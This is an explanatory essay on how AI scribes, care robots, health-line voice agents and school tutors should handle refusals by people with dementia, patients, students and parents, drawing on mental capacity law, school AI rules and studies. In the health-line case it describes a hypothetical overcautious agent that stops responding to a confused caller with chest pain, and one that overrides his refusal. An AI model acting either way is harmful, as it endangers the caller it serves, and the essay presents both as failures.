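
A man with dementia who can't decide whether to sell his house may still be able to decide whether an AI scribe records his appointment. Decision-making capacity is specific to one decision at one time, so a note in his record that he "lacks capacity" doesn't establish whether he can refuse the scribe today.

Fogal and Schwan (2023) explain in *Ditching decision-making capacity* that, in medicine, decision-making capacity determines whether patients may make their own decisions or need a surrogate to take part in them.

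### Tests of capacity

In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* sets the test. A person lacks capacity for a decision if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, permanent or temporary, leaves him unable to do any one of these things:

- understand the information relevant to the decision
- retain that information
- use or weigh it in deciding
- communicate the decision, by speech, sign language or any other means

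The relevant information includes the foreseeable consequences of saying yes, saying no or not deciding. For the scribe, the patient needs to understand roughly that software will record the visit, that a company will receive the recording, and that the doctor will type the notes if he doesn't agree. He doesn't have to know what a language model is. He may have had capacity when he answered even if he forgets the conversation within hours.

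The opening principles of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* protect people who refuse. Everyone must assume that a person has capacity unless somebody establishes otherwise, and must take all practicable steps to help him decide before concluding that he can't. Official commentary on the Act suggests finding a comfortable setting or an expert who can help him express his views. An unwise choice is not enough to prove incapacity, so a patient is entitled to turn down a scan-reading tool with a better record than his radiologist, even if that is a mistake.

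US clinical ethics defines capacity by four abilities: understanding the information, appreciating the consequences, reasoning about the options and communicating a choice. Appreciation is the main difference from the English wording. *The role of the ethics expert in Spanish legislation on euthanasia* describes it as recognising the relevance of the information. A woman may understand that fall detectors bring help quickly, yet insist, an hour after staff picked her up off the floor, that she never falls. An English assessor would probably reach the same result by asking whether she could use or weigh the information.

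According to *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment* (Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues, 2026), Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities promotes *supported decision-making*, which aims to preserve people's autonomy and minimise restrictions based on disability. Staff following this approach start by asking what help a person needs to decide. For example, they might show her a robot while it is switched off, with a friend beside her. English law also requires help, but lets someone else decide if the person still cannot.

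All of this can be hard on people who know what they want but can't explain it. Appel (2026) argues in *Irrational People Have Rights Too* that medicine demands a rationality that the law doesn't require for high-stakes social and economic decisions. Appel would follow a patient's values if others know them, and the patient's consistent preferences if they don't. This approach suits refusals of AI, because many people with full capacity dislike talking to machines and couldn't say why.

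### Why a no can count without capacity

Someone who accepts an AI may be agreeing to things he has to understand first, such as a company holding a recording of him, while refusing an optional AI usually leaves him where he was. If staff honour a refusal he didn't really mean, he misses a benefit they can offer again tomorrow, but ignoring one he did mean forces something on a person who may have little other control over his day.

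A person's dissent can matter even when she lacks the capacity to make a legally binding decision, and so can't validly say yes or no. A resident who turns her face from a talking screen has given evidence that she dislikes it. Under the Act, anyone deciding in her best interests must consider her present wishes and feelings as well as her past ones.

The rules for research are stricter. Section 33, in *Part 1 Persons who lack capacity*, bars researchers from doing anything to which a participant without capacity "appears to object", by resistance or otherwise. The only exception is for actions intended to protect him from harm or reduce pain or discomfort. His interests also outweigh those of science and society.

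Ordinary care has no such veto, and it would be dangerous to let a delirious patient veto antibiotics. But a care home trying out a companion robot is close to doing research, since nobody knows yet whether the robot will help a particular resident. The research rule is a reasonable default for any AI the person can safely do without.

Dementia researchers also look for *assent*, here meaning willingness shown by someone who may be unable to give legal consent. In *Use of a Social Robot (LOVOT) for Persons With Dementia*, a four-week study at three Danish nursing homes, some residents signed the consent form themselves, but a spouse, daughter or son signed for most. A relative's signature can't show whether the resident wants the robot near her on a given day.

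*Distributed agency in HRI* describes one way to find out what the person wants. Researchers brought a remote-controlled robot into a home for people with severe dementia, with the consent of legal guardians. Only residents started any close or physical contact, and staff could step in. The researchers didn't question the residents, because decisions can easily overwhelm people with dementia. An AI that checks for distress by asking "Would you like to continue?" every two minutes could therefore distress the person.

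### When honouring a no does harm

Nordgren (2017), in *How to respond to resistiveness towards assistive technologies among persons with dementia*, notes that people with dementia often refuse medicine, meals and showers as well as devices. Some haven't understood the question, or find it easiest to say no. Others are reacting to a carer who speaks too fast or talks to them like a child. Some understand well enough and have sensible reasons for refusing.

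Nordgren recommends accepting a refusal by default, and being more reluctant to press people to accept technology than to accept ordinary care. Food and medicine are essential, whereas most assistive devices are extras that might help.

Fall detectors are the difficult case because a person who lies undiscovered on the floor can become dehydrated or dangerously cold, and someone with severe dementia may be unable to press an alarm button. Nordgren thinks that even deception or coercion might be justified for people who fall very often. An example of deception is installing a new floor without telling the person that it contains sensors. Nordgren doubts that hiding a GPS tracker in someone's shoes could be justified, because a carer or relative could accompany them on the walk instead.

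The objection to honouring every dissent is sound, but it applies only where a particular function prevents serious harm and nothing more acceptable would prevent it. A fall sensor doesn't need a camera or a voice. If the sensor is hidden, the resident can no longer object to it, so a home should first try a visible sensor and more frequent checks.

Treating a refusal as permanent can also cause milder losses. In *Using a Robot to Address the Well-Being, Social Isolation, and Loneliness*, care staff saw residents with dementia enjoy video calls with their families through a robot. One man smiled and did not become agitated afterwards. If staff had removed the robot for good the first time he waved it away, he would have lost those calls. A refusal should therefore end the session without ruling out another offer. Staff also need a limit on offers so that they don't repeat them until he gives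 in.

Counts of how often people with dementia refuse robots or voice assistants are hard to find, because studies tend to measure acceptance. *Cultural Feasibility of Conversational Robots for Dementia Care in India* reports questionnaire answers from 11 people with dementia and 11 caregivers who had tried three conversational systems. About 80% of respondents agreed that Amazon's Alexa could improve social interaction skills, against 78% for an on-screen robot and 65% for a physical one. These figures include the caregivers, who answered partly from observation. Someone who thinks Alexa could be useful may still not want it to talk during dinner.

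A resident may also object to one robot but not another. *Independent Living for Older Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, a review, found that most participants wanted small robots with a realistic, familiar appearance and liked mechanical or toy-like ones less. Care staff interviewed for *The ethics of pet robots in dementia care settings* wanted to match the robot to the resident's life history, including which animals she liked.

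### What the AI may do

An AI can help a confused person without judging her capacity to decide. It can notice when a caller asks the same question three times, gives answers that don't fit, or doesn't know where she is. A bad line, deafness, a second language or faulty transcription can produce the same signs, so the AI should first use shorter sentences, ask one question at a time, and repeat anything important in different words.

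If that doesn't work, the AI should stop anything optional, such as the recording, and call a human. It should report what happened, such as "She asked what day it was three times", and leave out any diagnosis, such as "caller lacks capacity", because a diagnosis may keep the nurse from forming her own view.

Rephrasing can easily turn into pressure. One of Nordgren's examples for carers is "This is just a test, don't you want to try", which would be a lie if there were no test. An AI should use neutral wording such as "Shall I turn this off?" Nordgren also lists rewards and appeals to the doctor's authority. Only a person who knows the resident should use those, if anyone does, because the AI's maker gains when she says yes.

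The AI also should not secretly test people's capacity to decide. *Undisclosed probing into decision-making capacity* argues that a psychiatrist who assesses capacity without the patient's knowledge may breach privacy, trust and case law. A voice agent that asked what year it is on every call, without explaining why, would be assessing thousands of people in this way.

### AI that assesses capacity

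There is a reasonable case for using AI in capacity assessments. *Ethical considerations for the use of artificial intelligence in medical decision-making capacity* (MacIntyre, Cockerill and colleagues, 2023) points out that human assessors have no universal objective standard, that many lack formal training, and that doctors commonly overestimate how well patients understand health information. Clinicians also request formal assessments more often for minority patients. AI might warn a psychiatrist that an assessment is probably unnecessary, or suggest that a patient is struggling only because nobody has explained the treatment well. Avoiding needless assessments is useful because being assessed can itself harm a patient's relationship with the doctor.

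MacIntyre and colleagues do not expect AI to replace human assessors soon. They worry about biased data, opaque reasoning and unclear responsibility, and about patients who don't want AI involved.

Aydogan and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet on written summaries of 234 Turkish court referrals. Each model had to recommend full guardianship, one of three other measures, or none, and the researchers compared its answers with those of a board of three medical specialists. The best model agreed with the board in 86.3% of cases, but a program that always recommended full guardianship would have agreed in 65.8%.

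The models did worst on 27 people for whom the board had recommended a measure that adults can request for themselves because of old age, disability or serious illness. They matched the board in about 30% of these cases and mostly recommended full guardianship instead. The summaries left out an important fact, which was whether the person had asked for help. Still, wrongly recommending full guardianship is the worst error, since it takes the most freedom from people who could still make some of their own decisions. These models are about a year old, and newer ones might do better with fuller records.

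In a smaller part of the same study, two specialists revised their initial recommendation in 6.7% of cases when they saw an AI's answer and in 13.3% when they did not. Aydogan and colleagues tentatively interpret the lower rate as a sign of more consistent decisions, but it could also mean that the specialists deferred to the AI.

A more modest use is to flag patients whom a clinician should check. Sandlin, Arze and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-Supervision Expectation–Maximization Framework for Identifying Decisional Vulnerability in Older Emergency Department Patients*, built such a model from hospital records. Three clinicians reviewed 2,000 patients' charts to provide a reference, but they reached a definite, unanimous judgement on only 708. The researchers then tested the model on 284 of those clearer cases:

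| Clinicians' judgement from the chart | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Lacked capacity | 37 | 97 |
| Had capacity | 7 | 143 |

Most flags were right, but the model missed 97 of the 134 patients judged to lack capacity. Those 97 made up about 40% of the patients it did not flag. A flag is therefore a reason for a doctor to talk to the patient, but doctors can't take the absence of one as reassurance. The clinicians judged capacity from charts without meeting the patients, so the test doesn't show how well the model would match a bedside assessment.

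Better scores would still not justify letting the AI decide whether a person has capacity. Under the English Act, a person can understand information if he understands an explanation suited to his circumstances. For someone who distrusts machines, that explanation probably comes from a human, so his failure to understand the AI doesn't show that he can't understand the information. The deployer also has a conflict of interest, because it could disregard the refusals of anyone its system found incapable.

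Refusing care already raises suspicion about a patient's capacity to decide. Sandlin and colleagues note that emergency departments typically assess capacity formally only after something overt, such as a patient refusing recommended care. Mirza, Angelova and Thearle ask whether doctors disproportionately challenge the capacity of patients who decline treatment. An objection to AI should never by itself trigger an assessment. If a patient has refused AI analysis of his case, that refusal should also cover AI analysis of his capacity.

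### Proxies and advance statements

Who assesses a person's capacity depends on the decision. *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a guide from the mental health charity Mind, explains that friends and family can assess it for simple daily matters, while a health professional may have to for medical treatment. A carer can therefore judge whether a resident is able to decide about a robot in her room. If she is, her daughter can't accept or refuse the robot for her.

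If the resident can't decide, staff should ask her daughter what her mother would have wanted. The daughter's answer carries more legal weight if she holds a *lasting power of attorney*, a document in which her mother gave her authority to make such decisions. If staff go against a decision within that authority, they can't rely on the Act's protection for care without consent. They may still give life-sustaining treatment, or act to prevent a serious deterioration, while they seek a court's decision. An attorney must also act in the person's best interests, so the daughter can't approve a robot merely because it reassures her.

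People can state their wishes about AI while they are well. A useful statement names functions and gives reasons, because the products will change:

> "I don't want a robot or a chatbot to keep me company. I would rather have fewer visits, as long as they are from real people. Software may help read my scans. If I need a fall sensor to stay at home, I accept one without a camera."

Under English law, an *advance decision* to refuse medical treatment has special force. A companion robot is hardly medical treatment, so the statement above would probably count as a written wish that staff must consider but need not follow. The best time to ask for such a statement is early in the illness. In *The Perceptions of People with Dementia and Key Stakeholders*, people interviewed about another robot thought such robots were most useful in mild to moderate dementia, when many people can still explain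 what they want.

A person's past and present wishes may conflict. Nordgren quotes the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, which holds that neither should automatically take precedence. Staff should weigh how strong each wish is, how important the decision is, and how much distress it causes. If a retired engineer once wrote that he loved gadgets but now cries when the robot approaches, staff should take it away.

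The opposite case is more difficult. A woman who wrote "no robots" may now stroke a robot cat and smile. If she wrote that because she feared robots would replace her carers, and her carers still come, there is a good argument for letting her keep the cat. In a research project, her earlier statement would bind the researchers unless she had withdrawn it.

AI might one day advise proxies too. Annoni (2024), in *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare*, expects that AI may soon predict which treatments a patient would accept or refuse. MacIntyre and colleagues cite the concern that such a prediction could undermine the values of a patient who objects to AI. It would also be an odd way to find out whether a patient wants AI in his care, because making the prediction already involves AI.

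### Delirium, drink and emergencies

Delirium, a sudden state of confusion that often comes with acute illness, can lift within days, and drunkenness passes sooner. The English Act requires anyone deciding for a person to consider whether that person is likely to regain capacity, and when. For most AI functions, the practical answer is to wait. If a drunk patient agrees to an AI scribe, the doctor should leave it off and ask him again when he is sober. If a patient refuses the scribe on arrival and accepts it once he is delirious, the doctor should still honor the refusal.

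A diagnosis doesn't show that a person is unable to decide. *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* raises doubts about consent from patients "not in a clear mind state". But it also cites research in which roughly half of patients in hospital with acute schizophrenia showed some impairment of capacity, so a clinic that assumed all such patients lacked capacity would be wrong about many of them.

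In an emergency, staff often can't wait. The Act protects people who give care without consent if they have taken reasonable steps to establish whether the patient lacks capacity, and reasonably believe that the patient lacks it and that the care is in the patient's best interests. This protection covers using force or restricting the patient's movement only if staff also reasonably believe it is necessary to prevent harm to the patient, and if it is proportionate to the likelihood and seriousness of that harm.

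When a person can't consent in an emergency, staff may use AI only as far as the emergency requires. If an unconscious man may be having a stroke and software can find the clot before a radiologist is free, the hospital has a strong reason to use it. It has no comparable reason to use an AI scribe to take notes. If staff know that he refused diagnostic AI when he was well, they should use a radiologist instead if one can read the scan just as quickly. If none can, they have to weigh his earlier refusal against the harm of waiting, and a valid advance decision covering that treatment would limit what they could do.

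According to the official notes on *Section 30* of the Act, urgent research may go ahead without the usual consultation only while the need for treatment is urgent. AI functions that staff start in an emergency should likewise stop when the emergency ends, unless the patient or his proxy agrees to them.

### A resident who pushes away a robot

A woman with dementia lives in a care home. Her daughter has approved a companion robot that moves, makes sounds and responds to touch. On its first afternoon, the woman pushes it away.

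1. A carer removes the robot. If it can detect the push, it should already have gone quiet and backed off. It shouldn't whimper, since that would be a way of making her feel guilty.
2. The carer writes down when it happened and what the robot was doing. Perhaps it was noisy, or arrived in the middle of her tea.
3. The next morning, when she is usually at her clearest, the carer shows her the robot switched off and asks, "Do you want this here?" She may well be able to decide. She needs to grasp that it is a machine, that it moves and makes noises, and that staff will take it away if she likes. If she understands this and says no, the matter is closed, whatever her daughter approved.
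4. If she can't decide, the carer asks the daughter what her mother used to enjoy. The daughter says that she kept cats and hated clutter. The home might try a robot cat, or a visit from a real one.
5. Staff offer the original robot at most twice more, on different days, leaving it within reach so that she can start the contact. If she pushes it away again both times, they stop. She has shown a consistent preference, even if she can't explain it.
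6. They tell the daughter why, and record what would justify another try, such as her mother reaching for a neighbour's robot.

Holding the robot in the mother's lap while she pushed at it would be restraint under the Act, and her loneliness is very unlikely to justify that. Her daughter may reply that she refuses everything at first, including baths she later enjoys. That is a good reason to offer the robot a second and third time, but not a fourth.

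If the robot also makes video calls and detects falls, staff should let her accept or refuse each function separately. A carer can hold up a tablet when the daughter rings, and a sensor by the bed can detect falls.

### A caller who says "no machines"

An AI voice agent answers a health line at night. The caller says, "No machines. Is that Margaret? My chest, it's tight, it's been tight since, no, no machines." His chest tightness may mean a heart attack. His confusion may be part of the same illness, or he may have been confused for years. The agent can't tell which, and it doesn't need to determine whether he has the capacity to decide, because every step it takes should be right either way.

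1. The agent treats "no machines" as a refusal and "my chest" as an emergency. It puts him at the front of the queue and alerts the nurse on duty.
2. It says only, "I'm getting a nurse now. Chest pain can be serious. Stay on the phone." Telling him to ring for an ambulance himself would suit most callers, but a confused man might hang up and never manage the second call. The line therefore needs staff who can send one for him.
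3. If no nurse has answered within about 20 seconds, the agent connects him to the ambulance service and asks one question, "Where are you?" This does continue the AI's involvement against his wishes. But an ambulance can't reach him without an address, and he remains free not to answer. The agent doesn't go on to assess his symptoms.
4. The nurse begins, "I'm a nurse, and I'm a person. Tell me about your chest." The agent leaves the call. She sees his number, any address he gave, and his own words, including "no machines".
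5. She sends the ambulance. If he says he doesn't want it, that is a new decision, because refusing to talk to an AI is not refusing treatment. She has to judge whether he can understand that he may be having a heart attack and weigh the risk of staying at home. The more dangerous the refusal, the more carefully she should check. If she reasonably believes that he can't decide, she can send the crew in his best interests, and they can assess him in person.
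6. She warns the crew about his words. By "machines" he may have meant the voice on the phone or the heart monitor they are about to attach, and they should explain the monitor before they reach for it.
7. When he is clear-headed, somebody asks whether he wants a person to answer in future. Until then, his record should carry the refusal, so that the next call goes straight to a human.

An overcautious agent would stop talking when he said "no machines" and leave him in an ordinary queue, which would follow his refusal exactly, but he might die waiting. An agent that decided he was too confused to refuse and went on to ask 20 questions about his symptoms would put him at just as much risk, because he might hang up.

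## When a student or parent refuses

A fifteen-year-old who doesn't want to use her class's AI tutor may understand what she is refusing better than many adults would. But where school AI rules give anyone a right to refuse, that right usually belongs to her parents.

School differs from a clinic or a billing line in other ways. The law may require a student to attend, so she can't leave. The teacher who hears her objection also grades her, which gives her a reason to keep quiet. And using AI may be part of what she has to learn, as in a course about chatbots, whereas a patient never has to learn to use an ambient scribe.

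### Four uses of AI

A student who refuses an AI tutor still needs practice and someone to tell her where she went wrong. A school can usually arrange both.

Someone who refuses AI marking is asking for a human to judge the work. Internet Policy Review's *University AI updates need renewed academic approval* reports that the University of Melbourne lets markers use AI for support if they review its output. The University of Sydney bars AI from giving marks in summative assessment, which counts towards a final grade, so its students have less AI marking to refuse.

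Having a human review an AI's mark may not be enough for a student who objects. Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,339 Greek teachers received a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong mark of five out of ten. Some teachers thought a colleague had set the mark, and others thought an AI had. When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from an AI ended up 22% further from the right mark than those who thought it came from a colleague. When it was too generous, the supposed source made no difference. If a student refuses AI, whoever grades her work should therefore do so before seeing any AI mark, much as a radiologist can read a scan with the software's annotations hidden.

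Cheating detection is the hardest use of AI to let people refuse, because students who had cheated would be the first to ask for an exemption. A school can run the same check on everyone without punishing anyone based on the software's result alone. A student who disputes the result could show her drafts or explain her essay to a teacher in person.

When coursework requires AI, how to handle a refusal depends on the purpose of the task. Times Higher Education's *When students conscientiously object to using AI* (2026) advises educators to ask whether using AI is a learning outcome or merely a tool. If a history class uses a chatbot only as a tool for finding sources, a student who objects can use a library catalogue instead. If the course teaches students to spot a chatbot's mistakes, nobody can skip that part, but a student who objects could correct a printed answer that her teacher had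 generated, without opening an account or typing anything into the chatbot. A student who refuses to work with AI output at all may need a different course.

A student who refuses AI can only choose an alternative if she knows in time which assignments require it. *From Caution to Adoption* (Sabourin, 2026) describes a small private university that has instructors label each assignment in the syllabus as prohibiting, permitting or requiring AI.

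### Rules that let people refuse

The *Oklahoma Responsible Technology in Schools Act* (2026) lets a parent opt a child out of "student-facing" AI tools at any time by writing to the school district. At least once a year, the district must also send parents a list of every AI tool it uses, who supplies it and what data it collects. Without that list, few parents would know which tools they could refuse.

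In Florida, by contrast, parents will have to opt in before their children interact directly with AI teaching tools, according to *Florida adopts classroom AI rules requiring parental permission* (Saunders, 2026). If a parent never reads the form, the child can use the tutor in Oklahoma but not in Florida. The text put to the vote, the Florida Department of Education's *Internet Safety Policy*, also requires schools to offer an alternative without AI that is "substantively comparable in instructional quality and access". Districts have until 1 July 2027 to adopt their policies, so some parents can't rely on these rules yet.

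Some districts and universities have their own policies. Chicago Public Schools promises that its schools will tell families which generative AI tools they use and how to opt out. The University of Missouri System's *Required Use of Gen AI* (2025) advises instructors to offer alternative assignments to students with ethical objections.

| Where | Who can refuse | What they can refuse | What the school should provide |
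|---|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma | A parent, in writing | Student-facing AI tools | Core content, with no academic penalty |
| Florida | A parent, by not opting in | Generative AI tools that the child uses directly | A comparable alternative without AI |
| Chicago Public Schools | Families | Generative AI tools in classrooms | A procedure for opting out |
| University of Missouri System | Students with ethical objections | Coursework that requires AI | An alternative assignment, as guidance to instructors |

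New York City and Los Angeles have gone further and removed student-facing generative AI from many classrooms, so nobody there has to object to it. New York City Public Schools' *AI and Screen Time Policy Updates* sets out a moratorium up to grade 8 for the 2026–27 school year, with limited use in high schools. A fifteen-year-old is normally in high school, so her class might still have an AI tutor. The Los Angeles moratorium covers all students, so her class would not have one there. Education Week (2026) reports that one Los Angeles board member didn't object to the moratorium but was uneasy that the board had never authorised it.

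Even a ban may not remove all AI. Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, says a ban is very difficult to enforce because AI is becoming part of so many ordinary digital tools. A parent's opt-out has the same weakness, since a child excused from the AI tutor may still write her essays in a word processor that offers to finish her sentences.

### Where no right exists

Neither Oklahoma's law nor Florida's rule lets students refuse AI themselves or lets parents refuse AI that works out of the child's sight. Florida's definition excludes tools that don't interact with students and tools that detect or classify, so a teacher can run a cheating detector without a parent's permission. Oklahoma's opt-out is similarly narrow, but the state forbids schools to use AI as the primary basis for grading or discipline.

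College students often have less protection than schoolchildren. The Florida Department of Education's *Artificial Intelligence (A.I.) Policies in Florida College System Institutions* has colleges notify the parents of enrolled minors, but gives neither parents nor students an opt-out. The University of South Florida's *Course Guidance* leaves the use of generative AI to each instructor and expects students to follow the course's policy.

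California requires community college courses to have a human instructor, but this does not give students a right to refuse AI. Under the California Legislature's *AB 2370* (2024), the instructor of record "shall be a person" who meets the minimum qualifications for the job. Legislators dropped a sentence from an earlier draft that would have allowed AI only as a "peripheral tool" for work such as course development, assessment and tutoring. Government Technology's *CA to Bar Community Colleges from Replacing Profs With AI* notes that the bill does not address AI for grading or tutoring. A college could therefore have an AI explain the material and mark the essays, as long as a qualified human was the instructor of record.

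California Legislature's *AB 2148* (2026) extends the idea to public schools by defining their employees and contractors as natural persons. The original bill was much stronger and would also have stopped employers from requiring educators to use educational technology. California Senate Committee on Education's *AB 2148* (2026) records that those provisions raised concerns about attendance systems, grading platforms and special education. The committee describes the surviving version as mainly a statement of legislative intent, so California's teachers didn't gain a right to refuse AI either.

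The EU's AI Act classes several educational uses of AI as high-risk, including deciding admissions, evaluating what students have learned, and watching for cheating during tests. An AI tutor that grades answers and uses the results to choose the next exercise probably counts too. Developers of high-risk systems have to manage risks and make human oversight possible, though the amending regulation of July 2026 postponed these duties until December 2027. The Act doesn't give students a right to refuse such a system, but it bans software that infers their emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. If software alone set a mark with serious consequences, such as a failed degree, Article 22 of the GDPR might entitle the student to human intervention.

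### Four disputes

At the University of Staffordshire in England, students on a coding course complained that AI appeared to have written their slides and sometimes narrated them. One student told the lecturer, "we're being taught by an AI". The university limited students' own use of AI. According to Semafor's *UK college students raise concerns over AI-generated coursework* (2025), which summarises the Guardian's reporting, the students confronted the university, but it reportedly kept using the material. California's rule wouldn't have helped them because they had a human lecturer.

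An MBA student complained that AI had written the feedback on a dissertation, which the university denied. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator, which reviews students' complaints in England and Wales, found it reasonable to trust the marker's account over an AI detection tool. Wonkhe notes that the adjudicator can't reconsider an expert's academic judgement, but can look into whether an expert made that judgement. Universities that agree with this decision should find it hard to justify convicting a student of cheating on a detector's result alone.

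In New Mexico, a mother objected to Amira, an AI tool that assesses children's reading. She said the school had collected her child's biometric data for a year without her knowledge, and she asked for the choice to opt out and use traditional tests instead. "I want my child assessed," she told the Albuquerque Journal (2026). State officials defended the tool to legislators in July.

Kelly Clancy, a New York mother, became alarmed when her son told her that AI reading assessments were replacing physical books in his classroom. Keierleber recounts in *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools* that she joined other parents in 2025 to demand a moratorium, and that the city announced one the following year. But the moratorium covers generative AI, so a reading assessment that uses another kind of AI might remain.

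### Reasons for refusing, and who decides

A student shouldn't have to give a reason for refusing an optional tool, but her reason can affect what would help.

- **Religion.** US parents may have a constitutional argument. In *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), the Supreme Court held that a Maryland school district had to let religious parents withdraw their children from lessons with certain storybooks while their lawsuit continued. That case was about what the books taught, so it is uncertain whether it would help a family that objects to an algebra tutor.
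- **Disability.** A child who stammers may get a misleading score from software that listens to her read, and needs a teacher to listen instead. Another child may depend on AI to turn speech into text. New York's moratorium exempts assistive technology in a student's disability plan, and a parent elsewhere who opts out of "all AI" should check that this doesn't include it.
- **Privacy.** The school may be able to turn off the recording or use a tool that needs no account. The New Mexico mother wanted more than that, because she didn't want an AI to assess her child at all.
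- **Learning unaided.** Some students want to get stuck and work it out. A teacher should find this the easiest reason to respect, since it is much of the point of homework.

A parent and child may disagree about using an AI tutor. In Oklahoma, a father can take his daughter off the tutor by written notice, even if she likes it. If she objects and he doesn't, the law gives her no right to opt out. But his permission doesn't require the school to make her use the tutor, so a teacher can usually still excuse her.

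If a tool is optional and has a good substitute, a refusal from either the student or a parent should be enough to stop its use. This lets a teenager overrule her parents, and Florida's rule stresses parents' "primary right" to direct their children's education. That objection is stronger when she would miss something her parents want her to learn than when she will do the same maths on paper. A fifteen-year-old who refuses twice has probably made up her mind, but a six-year-old's refusal may be a passing mood, so the teacher can end the session and offer the tool again another day.

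### The school's side

Alternatives take up teachers' time. Suppose a teacher has 120 students and four refuse the AI tutor. Giving each of them ten minutes of feedback a week adds 40 minutes to her work. If 24 refuse, it adds four hours, and the school has to give her that time or find someone else to do the work. Many teachers would also have to improvise. K-12 Dive cites a survey in which 82% of teachers had received no formal guidance on using AI in their jobs.

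Grades also have to be comparable. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) reports a study in which AI tended to give higher marks. If a university let each student choose an AI or human marker, those who chose the human might get lower marks for equally good essays. It would be fairer to have humans mark everyone's work whenever the grade counts, as Sydney's policy does.

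Schools also argue that students will need to know how to use AI, and many parents agree. Rubin, in *Survey*, describes a September survey in which 77% of parents wanted public schools to teach students to use AI tools effectively. Terry (2026), in *Parents Across Party Lines Want AI Banned From Classrooms*, reports a poll in which 56% wanted schools to block students' use of AI completely. If both polls are right, at least 33% of parents want both things. The two can be compatible, because a class can study a chatbot's mistakes on a projector without any student using one. But a student who refuses should know that this would be a poor way to learn to write good prompts.

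Some children may lose help they need. Casap, in *Will Kids Pay the Price for AI Panic?*, argues that blanket bans could deprive New Mexico's pupils of early help with reading, and opens with a comparison to vaccine refusal. The comparison is strained, since a child who reads aloud to a teacher instead of to Amira doesn't put other children at risk. But the worry is reasonable if the alternative is no reading test at all. Bellwether's *Agency in the Algorithm* (2026) also argues against all-or-nothing approaches, and recommends that districts involve parents before settling their policies.

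### A student who declines the AI tutor

The fifteen-year-old's class has twelve questions to do with the tutor this week. Before the first one, she types, "I don't want to use this." The tutor replies:

> "OK, I'll stop. You don't have to tell me why. I'll tell your teacher you'd like to do this week's questions without me, and they won't be marked as missed. There's a paper version on the class page under Week 6."

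The tutor doesn't mention how much her classmates like it or offer her an easier question to get her started. If she also turns down the paper version, she is refusing homework, and her teacher can deal with that as with any other student.

The promise about missed work is true only if the school has set up the software that way. Many systems would record 0 out of 12, and if that counted towards her grade, she would lose marks for refusing.

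The tutor then sends her teacher a message:

> "On Tuesday at 4.10 p.m., before question 1, she wrote, 'I don't want to use this.' I directed her to the paper version of Week 6. She has no score for this week. Could you let her know how she'll get feedback?"

This quotes her without guessing at her motives. A label such as "disengaged" could stay in her record long after everyone has forgotten what she typed.

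The teacher talks to her privately the next day and asks whether she objects only to the tutor or to other software too. She says it's only the tutor. She likes working things out by herself, and she doesn't want her parents reading what she types when she is confused. They might be able to, since Florida's rule, for instance, requires such tools to keep records of students' interactions for at least 30 days so that parents can see them.

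An equivalent task has to replace the help as well as the questions:

| What the tutor gives the class | What she gets |
|---|---|
| Twelve questions | The same twelve on paper |
| Hints when a student is stuck | One written hint per question, on the back of the sheet |
| Immediate feedback | Worked answers to the first four, so that she can check her method before going on |
| Corrections to later answers | The teacher's marks at the next lesson |
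| Harder or easier questions, depending on her answers | Two extra questions at each level, with the teacher's advice on which to try |

One question is about a taxi that charges a fixed fee plus a rate per mile. A three-mile ride costs $11 and a seven-mile ride costs $19, and she has to find the fee. The tutor would ask a stuck student what the extra four miles cost, and the back of her sheet has the same hint. They cost $8, which is $2 a mile, so three miles account for $6 of the $11 and the fee is $5.

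With the paper version, she could make the same mistake in questions five to twelve and not find out until the next lesson. Her teacher should tell her about this disadvantage. The paper version should take about as long as the tutor's, and she shouldn't have to write an extra page on why she objects to AI, because that would penalize her for refusing.

At the end of the unit the whole class takes the same test without the tutor, so her teacher can compare her result fairly with everyone else's. If she does badly, her teacher can suggest trying the tutor for the next unit, but one low mark is weak evidence that the paper version caused it, because some of the students who used the tutor will have done badly too.

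## Training the behaviour

A language model doesn't automatically stop when a student types "I don't want to use this". Developers train most models to be helpful, so a model may respond by offering help again. A deployer can change this behaviour with a *prompt*, the instructions the model receives before the conversation starts, or with a fixed rule in the software around the model. Further training can also change it by adjusting the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine what it writes.

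Training takes the most work, and an energy supplier usually can't change the weights of a commercial model on its own. A vendor that sells voice agents to hundreds of companies has more reason to train the behaviour.

### From a written rule to a trained model

The vendor starts with a rule precise enough that two people reading the same transcript would grade it the same way. "Respect the customer's wishes" is too loose, because a manager could argue that what the caller really wished for was a correct bill. A better rule would be:

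Once a caller has refused the AI, its next message must start a transfer or name another way to reach a person. It may ask one question if the transfer needs the answer. It must not offer to help, discuss the caller's problem or ask why they refused.

A supplier that allows one more offer when the queue is very long also has to write those conditions into the rule. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) cites audits of a customer-service test in which small ambiguities in the rules changed whether an agent passed.

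Next, the vendor needs conversations for training. Recordings of real calls show how people object, but a caller who refused AI may well not want a company to train an AI on her words. The vendor should ask her permission or pay people to act out calls.

A vendor can also have one language model play the caller and another the agent. Deng and colleagues gave each simulated user a profile that included an attitude to the assistant, such as resistant or dismissive. With only a profile, some users turned hostile immediately and others stayed emotionally flat, so the researchers added five stages of rising emotion. A vendor could adapt these stages so that a caller begins willingly, grows impatient and refuses on her twelfth turn.

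In a check of four voice systems, Bogavelli and colleagues had to rerun 12% of trials, nearly always because the simulated caller had strayed from its instructions, most often by hanging up too early. In training an agent to handle refusals, a simulated caller that gives in too easily would do more damage, because the agent would learn that pressing people works.

People then label where the caller refused in each conversation, what she refused, and whether the agent's reply was acceptable. The labellers should be people who rely on such services themselves, because an engineer who built the agent might mistake "oh no, not one of these" for small talk. Some should be old, hard of hearing or speakers of a second language. If three labellers disagree about whether a remark was a refusal, the vendor can label it as vague and train the model to ask what the caller meant.

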